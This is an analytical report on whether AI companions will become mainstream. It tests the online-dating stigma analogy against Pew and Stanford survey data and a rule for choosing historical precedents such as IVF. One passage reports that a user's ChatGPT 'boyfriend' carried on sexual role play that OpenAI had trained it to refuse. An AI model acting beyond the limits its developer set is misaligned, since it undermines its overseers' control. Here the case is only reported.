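# Forecasting mass adoption of AI companions from the decline of stigma around online dating

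## The argument from online dating and what it is meant to predict

AI companions are artificial intelligence systems that people use for company, emotional support or romance. Some companies make products only for this purpose. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users design a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI lets them talk with hundreds of characters, from celebrities to anime figures. Other people use a general assistant in much the same way, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a tool for writing, coding and advice. The practice carries some shame, and some users will not admit to it under their own names.

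Online dating once carried a stigma, as AI companions do now. Couples who met through a website used to make up other stories about how they met, but most no longer would. Some researchers, company founders and commentators infer from this change that AI companions will also become ordinary. Others expect stigma to limit their use to a small minority of people. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they rarely define "ordinary".

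### What people do with AI companions

A new Replika user answers questions about friendship and AI, creates an avatar with a backstory, and talks to it by text, voice or video. In *Replika is building your next friend*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, Replika co-founder Eugenia Kuyda said people usually talk to it a couple of times a day, with one long session before sleep. Some keep it to friendship, some want a mentor, and some fall in love. AI companions can also be robots. *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (Lacy, 2026) describes an 85-year-old woman living alone in Washington state who received one called ElliQ through a pilot programme for older people. She distrusted it at first but came to rely on it for conversation, activities and comfort.

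Users can turn a general assistant into a companion just by instructing it. Hill's *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) followed Ayrin, a 28-year-old nursing student who used ChatGPT's personalisation settings to tell it to respond as her boyfriend. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week with the chatbot, "Leo". It quizzed her on anatomy, suggested what to eat, and carried on a sexual role play that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. People also move between products. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that Sara Megan Kay discovered Replika in 2021 and has since used other AI tools to talk with, and make pictures of, the same virtual husband.

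Defining AI companions by what a product was designed for is too narrow to cover cases like these. The American Psychological Association's definition, which Lacy quotes, covers AI "specifically designed to simulate human companionship", which excludes Leo. Yet *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools currently dominate. This report therefore uses "AI companion" for any AI system that a person turns to for company, emotional support or romance, and "dedicated companion app" for products such as Replika that exist for such relationships.

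### Stigma, and the cases a forecast starts from

Public stigma is other people's disapproval of those known to do something. *Public knowledge, stigma, and social acceptance toward mental illness* follows the psychologist Patrick Corrigan in dividing it into stereotypes (beliefs about a group), prejudice (agreement with those beliefs, and the feelings that go with it) and discrimination (avoiding or excluding members of the group). For AI companions, the stereotype might be that users are desperate, the prejudice might be disgust, and the discrimination might be refusing to go on a second date with a user.

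Anticipated stigma is the disapproval a person expects to face if found out. In *Anticipated Stigma in Nursing*, King (2026) distinguishes it from perceived stigma (a general awareness that society disapproves), enacted stigma (actual mistreatment) and internalised stigma (taking the disapproval into one's view of oneself). King writes about patients who hide cannabis use from nurses, and an earlier study by King and colleagues found that people who expected to be looked down on were more likely to stay silent. One of the women Hill interviewed, who works in sales and has a husband and many friends, would discuss her ChatGPT partner only if her name stayed out of the newspaper. This is an example of anticipated stigma, whether or not anyone has ever insulted her.

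Public disapproval and users' fear of it can fade at different speeds. Other people may stop disapproving years before users stop hiding their use, and while users hide it, other people see few real cases that might change their stereotypes. Users who expect disapproval may also deny their use to pollsters, so when shame fades, part of any recorded rise in use may come from people becoming more willing to admit it.

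A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, one might start with the survival rate of restaurants in the same city, then adjust for the quality of its food. The argument from online dating uses a reference class of one case, which its advocates chose already knowing that online dating had lost much of its stigma.

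### The argument in steps

Written out, with the unstated step put in, the argument runs:

1. Online dating was shameful. (A claim about the past.)
2. The shame faded as use spread. (A claim about the past.)
3. AI companions are shameful now, for reasons similar to those that once made online dating shameful. (A claim about the present joined to a claim of likeness.)
4. Practices that are alike in this way go the same way. (A claim of likeness, which advocates usually leave unsaid.)
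5. So AI companions will become ordinary too. (The prediction.)

Old surveys can settle much about the two historical premises, but the word "as" in the second leaves the cause unclear. Growing use may have reduced the stigma, fading stigma may have brought in new users, or smartphones may have caused both changes. All three explanations fit the same history but lead to different forecasts.

The claims that AI companions resemble online dating are harder to check, and the forecast depends on them more. Online daters had to overcome the suspicion that they could not find anyone in the usual way. Users of AI companions face that suspicion and also the suspicion that they have not found anyone at all. If the only resemblance that matters is that both practices were embarrassing at first, as an advocate might reply, then the reference class should include every new practice that began that way,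 including those that stayed embarrassing or disappeared.

The conclusion conflates less stigma with more use. Beekeeping is rare but carries no stigma, and a third of adults could have a habit that most of them conceal. A forecaster could therefore be right about the stigma of AI companions and wrong about how many people will use them, or the reverse.

### Who has argued this way

A forerunner of the argument predates all the present products. In 2008 David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* had appeared the year before, told Choi, in *Humans Marrying Robots?*, that legal marriage between people and robots would be feasible by about the middle of the century. Levy pointed to marriages across racial lines and between men, which earlier generations had outlawed or thought mad, and to people who were forming strong attachments over the internet and even agreeing to marry. He thought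 the move from a chat room to a robot was "a very small step" because what counts is what the person at the keyboard experiences. This is purely a claim of likeness, and it treats the presence of a human at the other end as a detail.

Two communication researchers at Arizona State University made the dating-app version of the argument in April 2023, in *The robots are here and the pleasure seekers are going to fall*, an essay that Fortune republished from The Conversation. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel (2023) began with the couples who used to invent stories about how they met, and wrote that you are now an outlier if you did not meet your partner on an app. This is an exaggeration, since only about three in ten American adults had ever used online dating by 2019. They took the shift as evidence of how quickly romantic conventions can change, and concluded that sexual and romantic relationships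 with AI systems and robots would probably "become more common in the not-so-distant future".

That conclusion is cautious, and almost any growth would make it true. In a concession that bears on the third premise, the two researchers also wrote that society still stigmatises people who use sexual technology, and that the stigma is "even stronger" for romantic AI and sex robots. If AI companions start with more stigma than online dating did, the same process may take longer or stall.

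In Katie Couric Media's *Could You Fall in Love With an AI Chatbot?*, Van Ouytsel added sex toys as a second precedent and described how adoption could spread. As the technology improves and people talk about it more, some try it, the level of stigma "may fall", and the technology could go mainstream. In this account people start trying it before the stigma falls, so mass adoption depends on enough early users putting up with the shame.

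Kuyda made the comparison most bluntly at a Fortune conference in July 2023, where she likened the stigma around friendship and romance with chatbots to online dating in the early 2000s, when "people were ashamed to say they met online". "Now everyone does it," she said (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). She repeated the point on the podcast Pioneers of AI and offered some evidence that the stigma is fading. When Replika began, she said, people "would never tell anyone" about having an AI friend, and now the subject is in the news. But news coverage is a weak sign of acceptance, because it can be negative. In the same episode the host, Rana el Kaliouby, brought up headlines about a mother who had sued an AI company after her teenage son's suicide.

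Kuyda also had a financial interest in her forecast. She told Hadero (2024) that the company's goal was "de-stigmatizing romantic relationships with AI", at a time when Replika charged $69.99 a year for the version that offered romantic and intimate conversation. Her forecast could still be right, but it describes what her company was trying to bring about, so it deserves less weight than a forecast from someone with no stake in the outcome.

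Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is often grouped with the people who make this argument, but he shares only their conclusion. In April 2025 he told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that AI friends, therapists and girlfriends might carry "a little bit of stigma" today, but that society would in time "find the vocabulary" to explain why they are valuable. He did not mention online dating in that interview. He argued instead that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, and that when people value something others think is bad for them, the users are usually right. His case therefore rests on unmet demand and does not depend on the dating analogy. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Meta has its own assistant, which he said had almost a billion monthly users.

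Other forecasts are similar but vaguer. The venture capital firm a16z (2023) wrote that AI companions "will soon become commonplace", without the dating analogy. Bryony Cole, who hosts a podcast on the future of sex, told Hill in January 2025 that within two years it would be "completely normalized" to have a relationship with an AI. Cole set a deadline of January 2027 but gave no measure, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true, even given the same evidence. Salon's *Big Tech wants you to give up on dating humans* (2026) repeats a quotation from WIRED in which Amanda Gesselman, a psychologist at the Kinsey Institute, expects "quite a lot of young people" to have had an AI as their first romantic and sexual partner "in the coming years". This forecast is too vague for any count of young people to disprove.

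The rival view, the niche prediction, is that stigma will keep the share of adults who have ever used an AI companion below 10%. If the share stayed below 10% because people found AI companions dull, the prediction would be right about the level but wrong about the cause.

### A question that came out "ambiguous"

In May 2021, MaxR (2021) posted the question *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts that the site later scores. The question covered the period up to the end of 2024. The combined estimate of its 83 forecasters was 5.84 million customers. Forecasting closed in July 2023, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025.

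The words "customer base" show how easily this can happen. Replika alone offers three readings, and ChatGPT, if it counts, adds a fourth.

| Who counts as a customer | Number | How 5.84 million compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Replika subscribers, 2023 | 500,000 | about 12 times too high | Kahn |
| Active Replika users, 2023 | 2 million | about 3 times too high | Kahn |
| Everyone who has signed up for Replika since 2017 | over 30 million | at least 5 times too low | Pioneers of AI |
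| All ChatGPT users, January 2025 | over 300 million | at least 50 times too low | Hill |

The term "romantic" is just as vague. Replika sells friendship as well as love. In 2023 it blocked sexual talk in its main app and launched a separate brand, Blush, for users who wanted it. A count of romantic users could include people who treat the chatbot as a friend or only those who treat it as a lover, and it is hard to tell the two groups apart. Snapchat's chatbot, which 150 million people tried in its first two months, poses the opposite problem. a16z cited it as an early sign of AI companionship beyond boyfriends and girlfriends, but its makers had barred it from romance, and its top topics included pets and soccer.

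With clearer wording, a question could still fail if it depended on a figure that only the seller had. Private companies held the best data, and when Hadero asked in 2024 how many people paid for Replika, Kuyda declined to say.

Metaculus has a related question on when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. The community estimate on MaxR's page is October 2032, with a range from early 2029 to 2038. The question doesn't rely on company figures, but it measures acquaintance, which can be widespread while use is still rare. If 1% of adults had dated an AI, were spread evenly through the population and didn't hide it, a person with 100 acquaintances would have a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of knowing at least one of them. If they all hid it, most Americans would believe they knew no one who had dated an AI, so the result would depend on both how many people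 do it and how many admit it.

### Four choices and two thresholds

Forecasters have to specify what kind of relationship counts as adoption, how much use is enough, which products qualify and whose behaviour they are predicting. Each choice can change the forecast substantially.

In Verasight's *Nearly all Americans are unlikely to consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 8% said they were at all likely to consider an AI as a partner. But Kraft, in *They Fell in Love With A.I. Chatbots — and Found Something Real*, cites a study in which one in five American adults had already had an "intimate encounter" with a chatbot. The second figure is probably higher because the questions differ, since one explicit chat could count as an encounter without making the chatbot a partner. Kuyda and Zuckerberg both talk about friends as well as lovers, so a fair test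 of their forecast counts any companionship. This tilts the comparison with online dating in their favour, because people who only wanted to chat were never counted towards online dating's success.

The measure of use here is ever-use, the share of a population that has used something at least once. Surveys of online dating usually report that figure, and a comparison needs the same measure on both sides. Ever-use is generous, because someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day once, out of curiosity, counts as much as Ayrin, who spent 56 hours with Leo in a single week. People who quit also stay in the total, so a passing craze can raise the figure permanently. Daily use would be a better guide to how much AI companions matter in people's lives, but mass adoption would be much harder to reach by that measure.

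AI companions are defined here by use, so the count can't be limited to dedicated apps, which would leave out Ayrin. It also can't include every chatbot user, because people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet would then count towards mass adoption, and the threshold would be met immediately. Surveys therefore have to ask people what they use these products for, though the answers will vary with the wording of the question and with how embarrassed people are.

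The test covers American adults, mainly because the data on online dating is best for them. Limiting it to people in their twenties would probably give higher numbers, and including teenagers, whom Replika does not admit, might as well.

The quantity to forecast is the share of American adults who have ever used an AI companion of any kind. Below 10% is niche adoption, from 10% up to 30% is partial adoption, and 30% or more is mass adoption. The threshold for mass adoption is 30% because online dating had reached roughly that level in the United States by 2019. A result in the partial range would show that the niche prediction was wrong, but AI companions would still be less widely used than online dating. The forecast also needs a year, because a prediction of mass adoption with no deadline could never be proved wrong.

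Both thresholds are conventions. Nothing about a practice changes when its use rises from 9% to 11%, and 5% or 40% would also be reasonable choices. The upper threshold is less arbitrary because it comes from online dating, the advocates' own example, and it is lower than their language suggests. When Kuyda said that "everyone" meets online, about seven in ten American adults had never tried online dating.

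## Measuring how fast online dating lost its stigma

Online dating inherited some of its poor reputation from older ways of finding a partner among strangers. *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating* (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, 2020) reports that personal advertisements began to appear in publications around the 1700s. Readers long suspected the people who placed them of loneliness, fraud or loose morals. In 1965 students at Harvard started Operation Match, which ran questionnaires through a computer and posted each customer a list of names. Many customers treated the questionnaire as a game. Video dating companies of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Great Expectations, showed members filmed interviews with one another and became a standing joke about lonely single people. These services never accounted for many couples. *Online Dating* (Madden and Lenhart, 2006) found that in 2005 only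 1% of American internet users with a spouse or long-term partner had met that person on a blind date or through a dating service.

Commercial dating websites appeared in the mid-1990s, and early press coverage focused on deception. Madden and Lenhart quote a Florida newspaper that warned "cyberdaters" in 1995 that a chat partner called Bambi4You might really be a man. By June 2003 the tone had changed, and the New York Times ran the headline "Online Dating Sheds Its Stigma as Losers.com". Consumer spending on dating sites rose from about $40 million in 2001 to about $470 million in 2004. Hardly any national survey data on public attitudes existed until the autumn of 2005, when Madden and Lenhart's employer, now part of the polling organisation Pew Research Center, ran its first survey on the subject. Online dating was by then about ten years old, and no poll had recorded whether its stigma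 fell steeply in those years.

### What Pew asked in 2005, 2013 and 2015

Pew Research Center telephoned a random sample of Americans in each of these years and asked whether they agreed with statements about online dating. Its *Topline Questionnaire* for the 2015 survey gives the results for all three years. The table shows the share of internet users who agreed and the change in percentage points per year, calculated from the exact gaps between surveys, which were seven and a half years and then two years and two months.

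| Statement | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 | Points per year, 2005–2013 | Points per year, 2013–2015 | Points per year, 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating is a good way to meet people | 44% | 59% | 62% | +2.0 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| It is easier and more efficient than other ways of meeting people | 33% | not asked | 48% | – | – | +1.6 |
| It allows people to find a better match | 47% | 53% | 53% | +0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |
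| People who use online dating sites are desperate | 29% | 21% | 19% | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| It keeps people from settling down | not asked | 32% | 30% | – | −0.9 | – |

Each survey's results for internet users have a margin of error of two to three points. The eight-point fall in "desperate" between 2005 and 2013 is well outside that margin. The changes between 2013 and 2015, a two-point fall in "desperate" and a three-point rise in "good way to meet people", are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The rates of change for that period could therefore be zero, so the ten-year column is more reliable.

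The statements also measure different things. Those about whether online dating is a good or efficient way to meet people mostly measure its perceived usefulness, while the "desperate" statement is about the users and comes closest to measuring a stereotype. Someone can think online dating is useful and still look down on the people who use it. Responses to the usefulness statements shifted by between one and a half and two points a year, and responses to the "desperate" statement shifted by one.

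Part of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. The share of internet users who did not know whether online dating helped people find a better match fell from 15% in 2005 to 6% in 2015. Agreement rose by six points over the decade, but disagreement also rose, from 38% to 40%, so on this item online dating gained supporters without losing critics. The item "good way to meet people" shows a more genuine shift. Opinion was evenly split in 2005, at 44% on each side, and by 2015 those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by almost two to one.

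### Internet users and all adults

Reports of these surveys often mistakenly compare different groups of people. In 2005, Pew published answers only from internet users. In 2013 and 2015, it published separate results for internet users and all adults for each statement. Offline adults thought worse of online dating, so the figures for all adults are less favourable. In 2015, 23% of all adults called online daters desperate, compared with 19% of internet users.

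*Why Does Online Dating Still Carry A Stigma?* (Deitz, 2016), an article for the website Bustle, compared the 29% from 2005 with the 23% from 2015 and concluded from the six-point fall that attitudes had mostly not changed. But the 2005 figure covered only internet users, while the 2015 figure covered all adults. Among internet users in both years, the fall was ten points. The same mismatch cut the rise in "good way to meet people" from 18 points to 15. Pew's own summary made this mistake easy. In *5 facts about online dating*, Smith and Anderson (2016) wrote that online dating had "lost much of its stigma" and gave the 23% figure for all adults, with no earlier figure for comparison.

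The share of all adults who agreed with the "desperate" statement was 23% in both 2013 and 2015, because a rise among the offline adults surveyed cancelled a small fall among internet users. In 2015, 87% of adults used the internet and 19% of them agreed, so about half of offline adults must have agreed for the overall figure to reach 23% (0.87 × 19 + 0.13 × 50 ≈ 23). The same calculation for 2013 gives about a third. Pew interviewed only 357 offline adults in 2013 and 261 in 2015, so the apparent rise among them may be due to chance.

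Comparing only internet users still leaves a problem, because that group changed. About 70% of the people Pew interviewed in 2005 were online, against 87% ten years later. Madden and Lenhart found that internet users who thought online daters were desperate tended to have less experience online, so the newcomers probably raised the share who agreed and made the decline look smaller. As a rough correction, if between a third and a half of offline adults would have agreed in 2005, as they apparently did later, then the share of all adults who agreed fell from between 31% and 35% to 23%. That is a drop of 8 to 12 points, still about one point a year.

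### Users and people who had never tried it

In the 2015 survey, people who had dated online thought much better of it than people who had not (Smith, 2016, *15% of American adults have used online dating sites or mobile dating apps*).

| Statement | Had used online dating | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| A good way to meet people | 80% | 55% |
| Helps people find a better match | 62% | 50% |
| Easier and more efficient than other ways | 61% | 44% |
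| More dangerous than other ways of meeting | 45% | 60% |
| Keeps people from settling down | 31% | 32% |
| Its users are desperate | 16% | 24% |

The gap is widest on "good way to meet people", at 25 points. On "desperate" it is only eight points, and the margin of error for the 272 users in the sample is close to seven. One user in six agreed that online daters are desperate. Madden and Lenhart found a similar result in 2005, when 19% of online daters agreed, and suggested that these respondents were thinking of people they had met on the sites. Most who agreed had also had bad experiences there.

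Users' opinions hardly changed over the decade. Pew Research Center's *Online Dating & Relationships* (2013) found that 79% of users called online dating a good way to meet people, compared with 79% in 2005 and 80% in 2015. The share who called online daters desperate was 19%, 13% and 16% in 2005, 2013 and 2015, which shows no clear trend in samples this small.

The change in public opinion therefore took place almost entirely among people who had never dated online. We can estimate from the published figures that about 40% of internet users who had not tried online dating called it a good way to meet people in 2005, and about 58% did in 2015. If their views had not changed, growth in the number of online daters would have raised the share of all internet users who held this view by about three percentage points, but it rose by 18. This is encouraging for a forecaster because it means that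 a practice can gain approval from people who never take it up.

### Use grew later than approval

In 2005, 11% of internet users had been to a dating website, or about 16 million people and 8% of adults. In 2013, the share of internet users who had used one was again 11%. When Pew added people who had used a dating app on a phone, the total was also 11%, but of all adults rather than internet users.

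The press release that Pew Research Center issued with its 2013 results put use of dating sites at 3% of adults in 2008, which fits none of these other figures. The share of adults who have ever used a dating site cannot drop from 8% to 3% in three years, so the questions must have differed. Madden and Lenhart counted anyone who had gone to a dating site "or other site where they can meet people online", which would include people who looked once and left. Use may well have grown between 2005 and 2013, but its starting level isn't known exactly.

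Growth is clearer after 2013, with the share of adults who had ever used online dating rising from 11% that year to 15% by the summer of 2015, or just under two points a year. Among people aged 18 to 24, it rose from 10% to 27%, about eight points a year. Smith's sample included only 194 people of that age, with a margin of error of about eight points, but a 17-point rise is too large to attribute to chance. Phone apps account for much of the rise, since the share of this age group who had used one went from 5% to 22%. Among people aged 25 to 34, the group most likely to have used online dating in 2013, the share stayed at 22%.

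In Pew's next survey, in October 2019, 30% of adults said they had ever used online dating, double the share four years earlier. *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* (McClain and Gelles-Watnick, 2023) reports 30% again for July 2022. The newest figures come from the research firm SSRS, which also samples at random. *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (SSRS, 2026) gives 37% for 2024, 39% for 2025 and 37% for January 2026, and *The Public and Online Dating in 2025* (SSRS, 2025) breaks down the 2025 figure by age.

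| Survey | How people answered | Ever used, all adults | Ever used, young adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, spring 2013 | Telephone | 11% | 10% (ages 18–24) |
| Pew, summer 2015 | Telephone | 15% | 27% (ages 18–24) |
| Pew, October 2019 | Web | 30% | 48% (ages 18–29) |
| Pew, July 2022 | Web | 30% | 53% (ages 18–29) |
| SSRS, February 2025 | Web, with some telephone | 39% | 65% (ages 18–29) |

The doubling between 2015 and 2019 averages three and a half points a year, but some of it is probably an effect of the method. Anderson and colleagues warn that Pew moved from telephone interviews to a web questionnaire and changed the wording. Pew had previously asked about websites and phone apps separately, but combined them into one question in 2019. People also tend to admit embarrassing things more readily on a web form than to a telephone interviewer, so part of the rise may be users whom the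 earlier surveys missed. The gap of seven to nine points between Pew's 2022 figure and those from SSRS could also reflect either real growth or different panels of respondents.

At least some of the rise is real. The share of adults who had married or had a long-term relationship with someone they met through online dating went from 3% in 2013 to 12% in 2019, and people have less reason to forget or conceal such a relationship than an old dating profile.

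The claim that the stigma around online dating faded as its use spread rests on one decade of attitude data and a mostly later period of growth. Most of the recorded improvement in attitudes took place between 2005 and 2013, when use was growing slowly. Most of the recorded growth in use came after 2015, but Pew's 2019 and 2022 surveys no longer asked whether online daters were desperate or whether online dating was a good way to meet people.

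### What the later surveys asked instead

In 2019 Pew asked whether relationships that begin online are as successful as those that begin in person. 54% of adults said they were, 5% said they were more successful, and 38% said they were less successful. Of the questions in the later surveys, this one comes closest to measuring stigma, because it asks people to compare couples by how they met. Pew asked it only once, so the results show how common these views were in 2019 but not how fast they were changing.

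One of two other questions asked in both 2019 and 2022 was whether dating sites and apps are a safe way to meet people. The share of adults who said they were fell from 53% to 48%, or nearly two points a year, about as fast as the share calling online dating a "good way to meet people" had risen in the earlier decade. The decline came from people who had never used the apps, while users' views on safety held steady. Fear of meeting a criminal is different from contempt for people who date online, but the decline shows that opinion of online dating did not improve in every respect as it became common.

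The other repeated question was about how online dating affects relationships in general. Between the two surveys, the share answering "mostly positive" fell from 22% to 18%, and the share answering "mostly negative" fell from 26% to 21%. The share who saw no effect either way grew from 50% to 59%. This may be because online dating has become ordinary, and fewer people care enough to praise or condemn it.

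### How couples met

The other main record is How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a study by the Stanford sociologist Michael Rosenfeld. Researchers ask a nationally representative sample of adults how they met their partner, then sort the answers by the year each couple met, so one survey can cover decades. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) used a 2017 survey of about 3,500 adults.

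Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* reports that 2% of heterosexual couples who got together in 1995 met online, compared with 39% of those who got together in 2017. Over the same years, the share who met through friends fell from 33% to 20%, through family from 15% to 7%, and through work from 19% to 11%. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. Meeting online became much more common among same-sex couples than among heterosexual couples, and PinkNews' *Nearly two-thirds of same-sex couples meet online, says study* (2019) puts the share at 65% for 2017.

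The share of heterosexual couples who met online grew faster after 2009. Stanford News (2019) puts it at 22% for couples who met that year, so it rose about 1.4 points a year from 1995 to 2009 and 2.1 points a year from 2009 to 2017. Pew's change of method cannot explain this growth, because people in every cohort answered the same 2017 questionnaire. The estimates, including the 39% for 2017, are still less exact than they look, because people have to remember how they met and few couples in any sample got together in a single year.

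Rosenfeld's figure is also easy to misread as a share of all couples. In 2022, McClain and Gelles-Watnick found that only 10% of American adults with a partner had met that partner on a dating site or app, because most of the couples had formed before online dating was common. Pew's figures are lower than Rosenfeld's even for recent couples. Smith and Anderson wrote in 2016 that 88% of people who had been with their partner for five years or less had met without a dating site, which leaves 12%. Some of the gap exists because Rosenfeld's "online" also includes social networks, chat rooms and games.

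Rosenfeld's team surveyed the 2017 respondents again in 2020 and 2022. Because these waves follow the same people and add few new couples, they are better for studying which relationships last than for extending the trend.

Rosenfeld told Stanford News that "the stigma of meeting online seems to have worn off". He was right to say "seems", because the evidence is what couples did, and a couple can meet on an app and still tell their parents that they met in a bar. *Disintermediating your friends* provides a little evidence about secrecy. It reports that the share of online couples who had a third person's help in meeting has declined, so fewer of them have a friend or relative who knew from the beginning. Online dating let people look for a partner without telling anybody, which may have let it spread while the stigma was still there.

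### Disappointed users and signs of decline

Figures for recent use are lower and less steady than figures for ever having used online dating. Pew found that 11% of adults had used a dating site or app in the past year in 2019, and 9% in 2022, a difference that could be mostly sampling error and rounding. SSRS asked about current use, and in February 2025 found that 7% of adults and 16% of those under 30 were using a dating site or app. SSRS's *Online Dating 2026* (2026) put current use in January 2026 at 10% of those under 30, 8% of people aged 30 to 49, and 2% of those over 50. Combining the groups gives about 5% of all adults.

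The steep drop from 16% to 10% among young adults in a year is likely real, but another survey is needed to confirm it. A survey of 2,000 adults includes perhaps 400 people under 30, and a gap of around five points between groups of that size can arise by chance.

Evidence of disappointment is stronger. Anderson and colleagues found that 45% of people who had used the apps in the past year said they felt more frustrated, while 28% said they felt more hopeful. In 2022, 88% of recent users had at least sometimes felt disappointed by the people they saw on the apps, although 79% had at least sometimes felt excited. About half of people who had ever used the apps thought they had come across a scammer. Recent users had also become the most pessimistic group about whether the apps work. About four in ten said online dating had made it harder to find a long-term partner, compared with 19% of people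 who had never tried it.

The general public is not fond of the apps either. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Still Don't Care for Dating Apps* (2026) found in July that 47% of American adults viewed them unfavourably, 24% were not sure, and fewer than a third viewed them favourably. These results had changed little since 2022.

None of this shows that the stigma has come back, since a person who deletes a dating app in frustration is not usually ashamed of having had one. It does show that people can approve of a practice and still be unhappy with it. In 2015, people who had used online dating had a better opinion of it than people who hadn't, but by 2022 they had a worse opinion of it as a way to find a lasting partner.

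### Whether "collapse" is the right word

The stereotype that online daters are "desperate" faded gradually, although people who cite online dating as a precedent often talk as though its stigma collapsed. Even in 2005, only 29% of internet users agreed with the stereotype, while 61% disagreed. Ten years later, 19% still agreed. That is a drop of about a third, at a rate that would halve the share roughly every 16 years.

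The case for a dramatic change is stronger on usefulness, where opinion moved from an even split to a clear majority in favor. Aaron Smith, who ran the 2013 survey, said then that online dating had become "much more culturally accepted", and the figures support that. But people can accept online dating as sensible and still look down on those who need it.

"Collapse" could also describe a change that Pew did not measure, in how much couples feared being judged for meeting online. Couples who made up stories about how they met were acting on this fear, known as anticipated stigma, but none of these surveys tracked how many couples hid the truth from year to year. The fear may have disappeared faster than the stereotype behind it, particularly among the young. Deitz wrote in 2016 that every single person she knew had tried online dating or was trying it, although 85% of American adults never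 had. People in her circle probably had little reason to hide that they had met a partner online.

The stereotype may also have faded further since 2015. If it kept fading at the same pace, between 7% and 12% of internet users would hold it now. This extrapolation covers more than a decade, during which use of online dating at least doubled and users grew disillusioned. Either change could have altered the pace.

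The measured rate is more useful for forecasting than the word "collapse" because it is more definite. If half of adults thought people who took up some new practice were desperate, and that belief faded as it did for online dating, the share would take between 20 and 30 years to fall to one in five, depending on whether it fell by a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion each year.

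## Choosing other intimate technologies to compare

The online dating surveys measure one rate of change, but they can't show how often technologies that start out embarrassing become respectable. To estimate that, a forecaster needs other technologies that people at first disapproved of, including some that never became respectable.

Failures are harder to collect because people forget them. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose twenty new products for love or sex met with disapproval, and five of them lost their stigma. The true success rate is 25%. Thirty years later, people remember all five successes, because they still use them, but only three of the failures. Anyone relying on memory will count five successes out of eight, or 63%.

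Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* shows the bias. In it, the science writer Ronald Bailey described a pattern in which the public first recoils from a technology and then embraces it. His examples were all technologies that the public had come to accept. They included birth control, which an American law of 1873 punished with up to five years' hard labour, and donor insemination, which the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make a crime in 1958. Bailey then predicted that most people would accept human cloning too, once a healthy clone was born. So far the public has not moved that way. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that cloning humans has typically been among the least accepted practices since the pollster began asking in 2001. *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (Arnold, 2026) reports that only 9% of Americans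 found it morally acceptable in 2026. Bailey could fairly reply that nobody has yet produced a healthy clone, but examples drawn only from accepted technologies can't show how often disgust lasts.

Some writers rely on a single technology that became accepted. An article in The Conversation used the history of in vitro fertilisation to argue that fears about gene editing could fade too. The argument from online dating to AI companions has the same form.

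### Structured analogies and a rule for picking cases

Forecasters have a more disciplined way to use precedents. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list similar past situations, rate how similar each was to the current one, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the current situation. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. Having someone else derive the forecast makes it harder for an expert to choose a conclusion first and then find a precedent to support it.

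The two researchers tested the method by asking experts to predict what the parties in eight conflicts would decide. Experts who forecast without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help.

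These results are only modest evidence for using several cases rather than one. Experts with firsthand knowledge of two relevant precedents may be better informed, and might have forecast well by any method. Predicting how a dispute will end also differs from predicting how a society will feel about a product in twenty years.

To apply the method to AI companions, a forecaster should first fix a rule for which cases to admit. A reasonable rule has three conditions:

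1. The technology serves sex, romance or reproduction.
2. There is a record of disapproval from its early years.
3. At least two dated measures of attitudes or use exist.

The first condition excludes things such as mobile phones and tattoos, which might also have embarrassed their first users but had little to do with intimacy. The second excludes technologies that were never stigmatized. The third makes it possible to check whether anything changed.

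Stigma counts as having fallen if disapproval has clearly declined or now comes from a small minority. Use counts as having spread if the technology has become a usual choice among people who have a reason to want it. This standard for use is looser than the 30% threshold for mass adoption because some technologies are of no use to most adults.

Nobody can apply such a rule without some knowledge of the outcomes, since any adult already knows roughly how birth control or pornography turned out. Writing the rule down still helps, because readers can then see whether a forecaster later drops an inconvenient case. Judging how closely each case resembles AI companions is a separate task that requires comparing the technologies feature by feature.

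### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation, or IVF, means fertilising an egg in a laboratory dish and placing the embryo in the womb. Many people objected before it had worked. Reason cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In the 1970s the US government suspended funding for the research and Congress considered a ban.

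Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Ten days later Gallup began asking Americans about the procedure, and found that 60% favoured it and 27% opposed it. When asked if they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, 53% said yes. Approval was 75% among people who could explain the procedure and 53% among those who couldn't. The poll appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a set of papers for the US health department.

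The same volume contains a Harris survey of 1,501 women from that week, in which 52% approved and 24% disapproved. Most women accepted IVF as a new way to form a conventional family. While 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not conceive, only 22% would have offered it to single women with the same problem, and 11% to lesbians or gay men. The survey also found that 63% wanted doctors to wait for more tests on birth defects.

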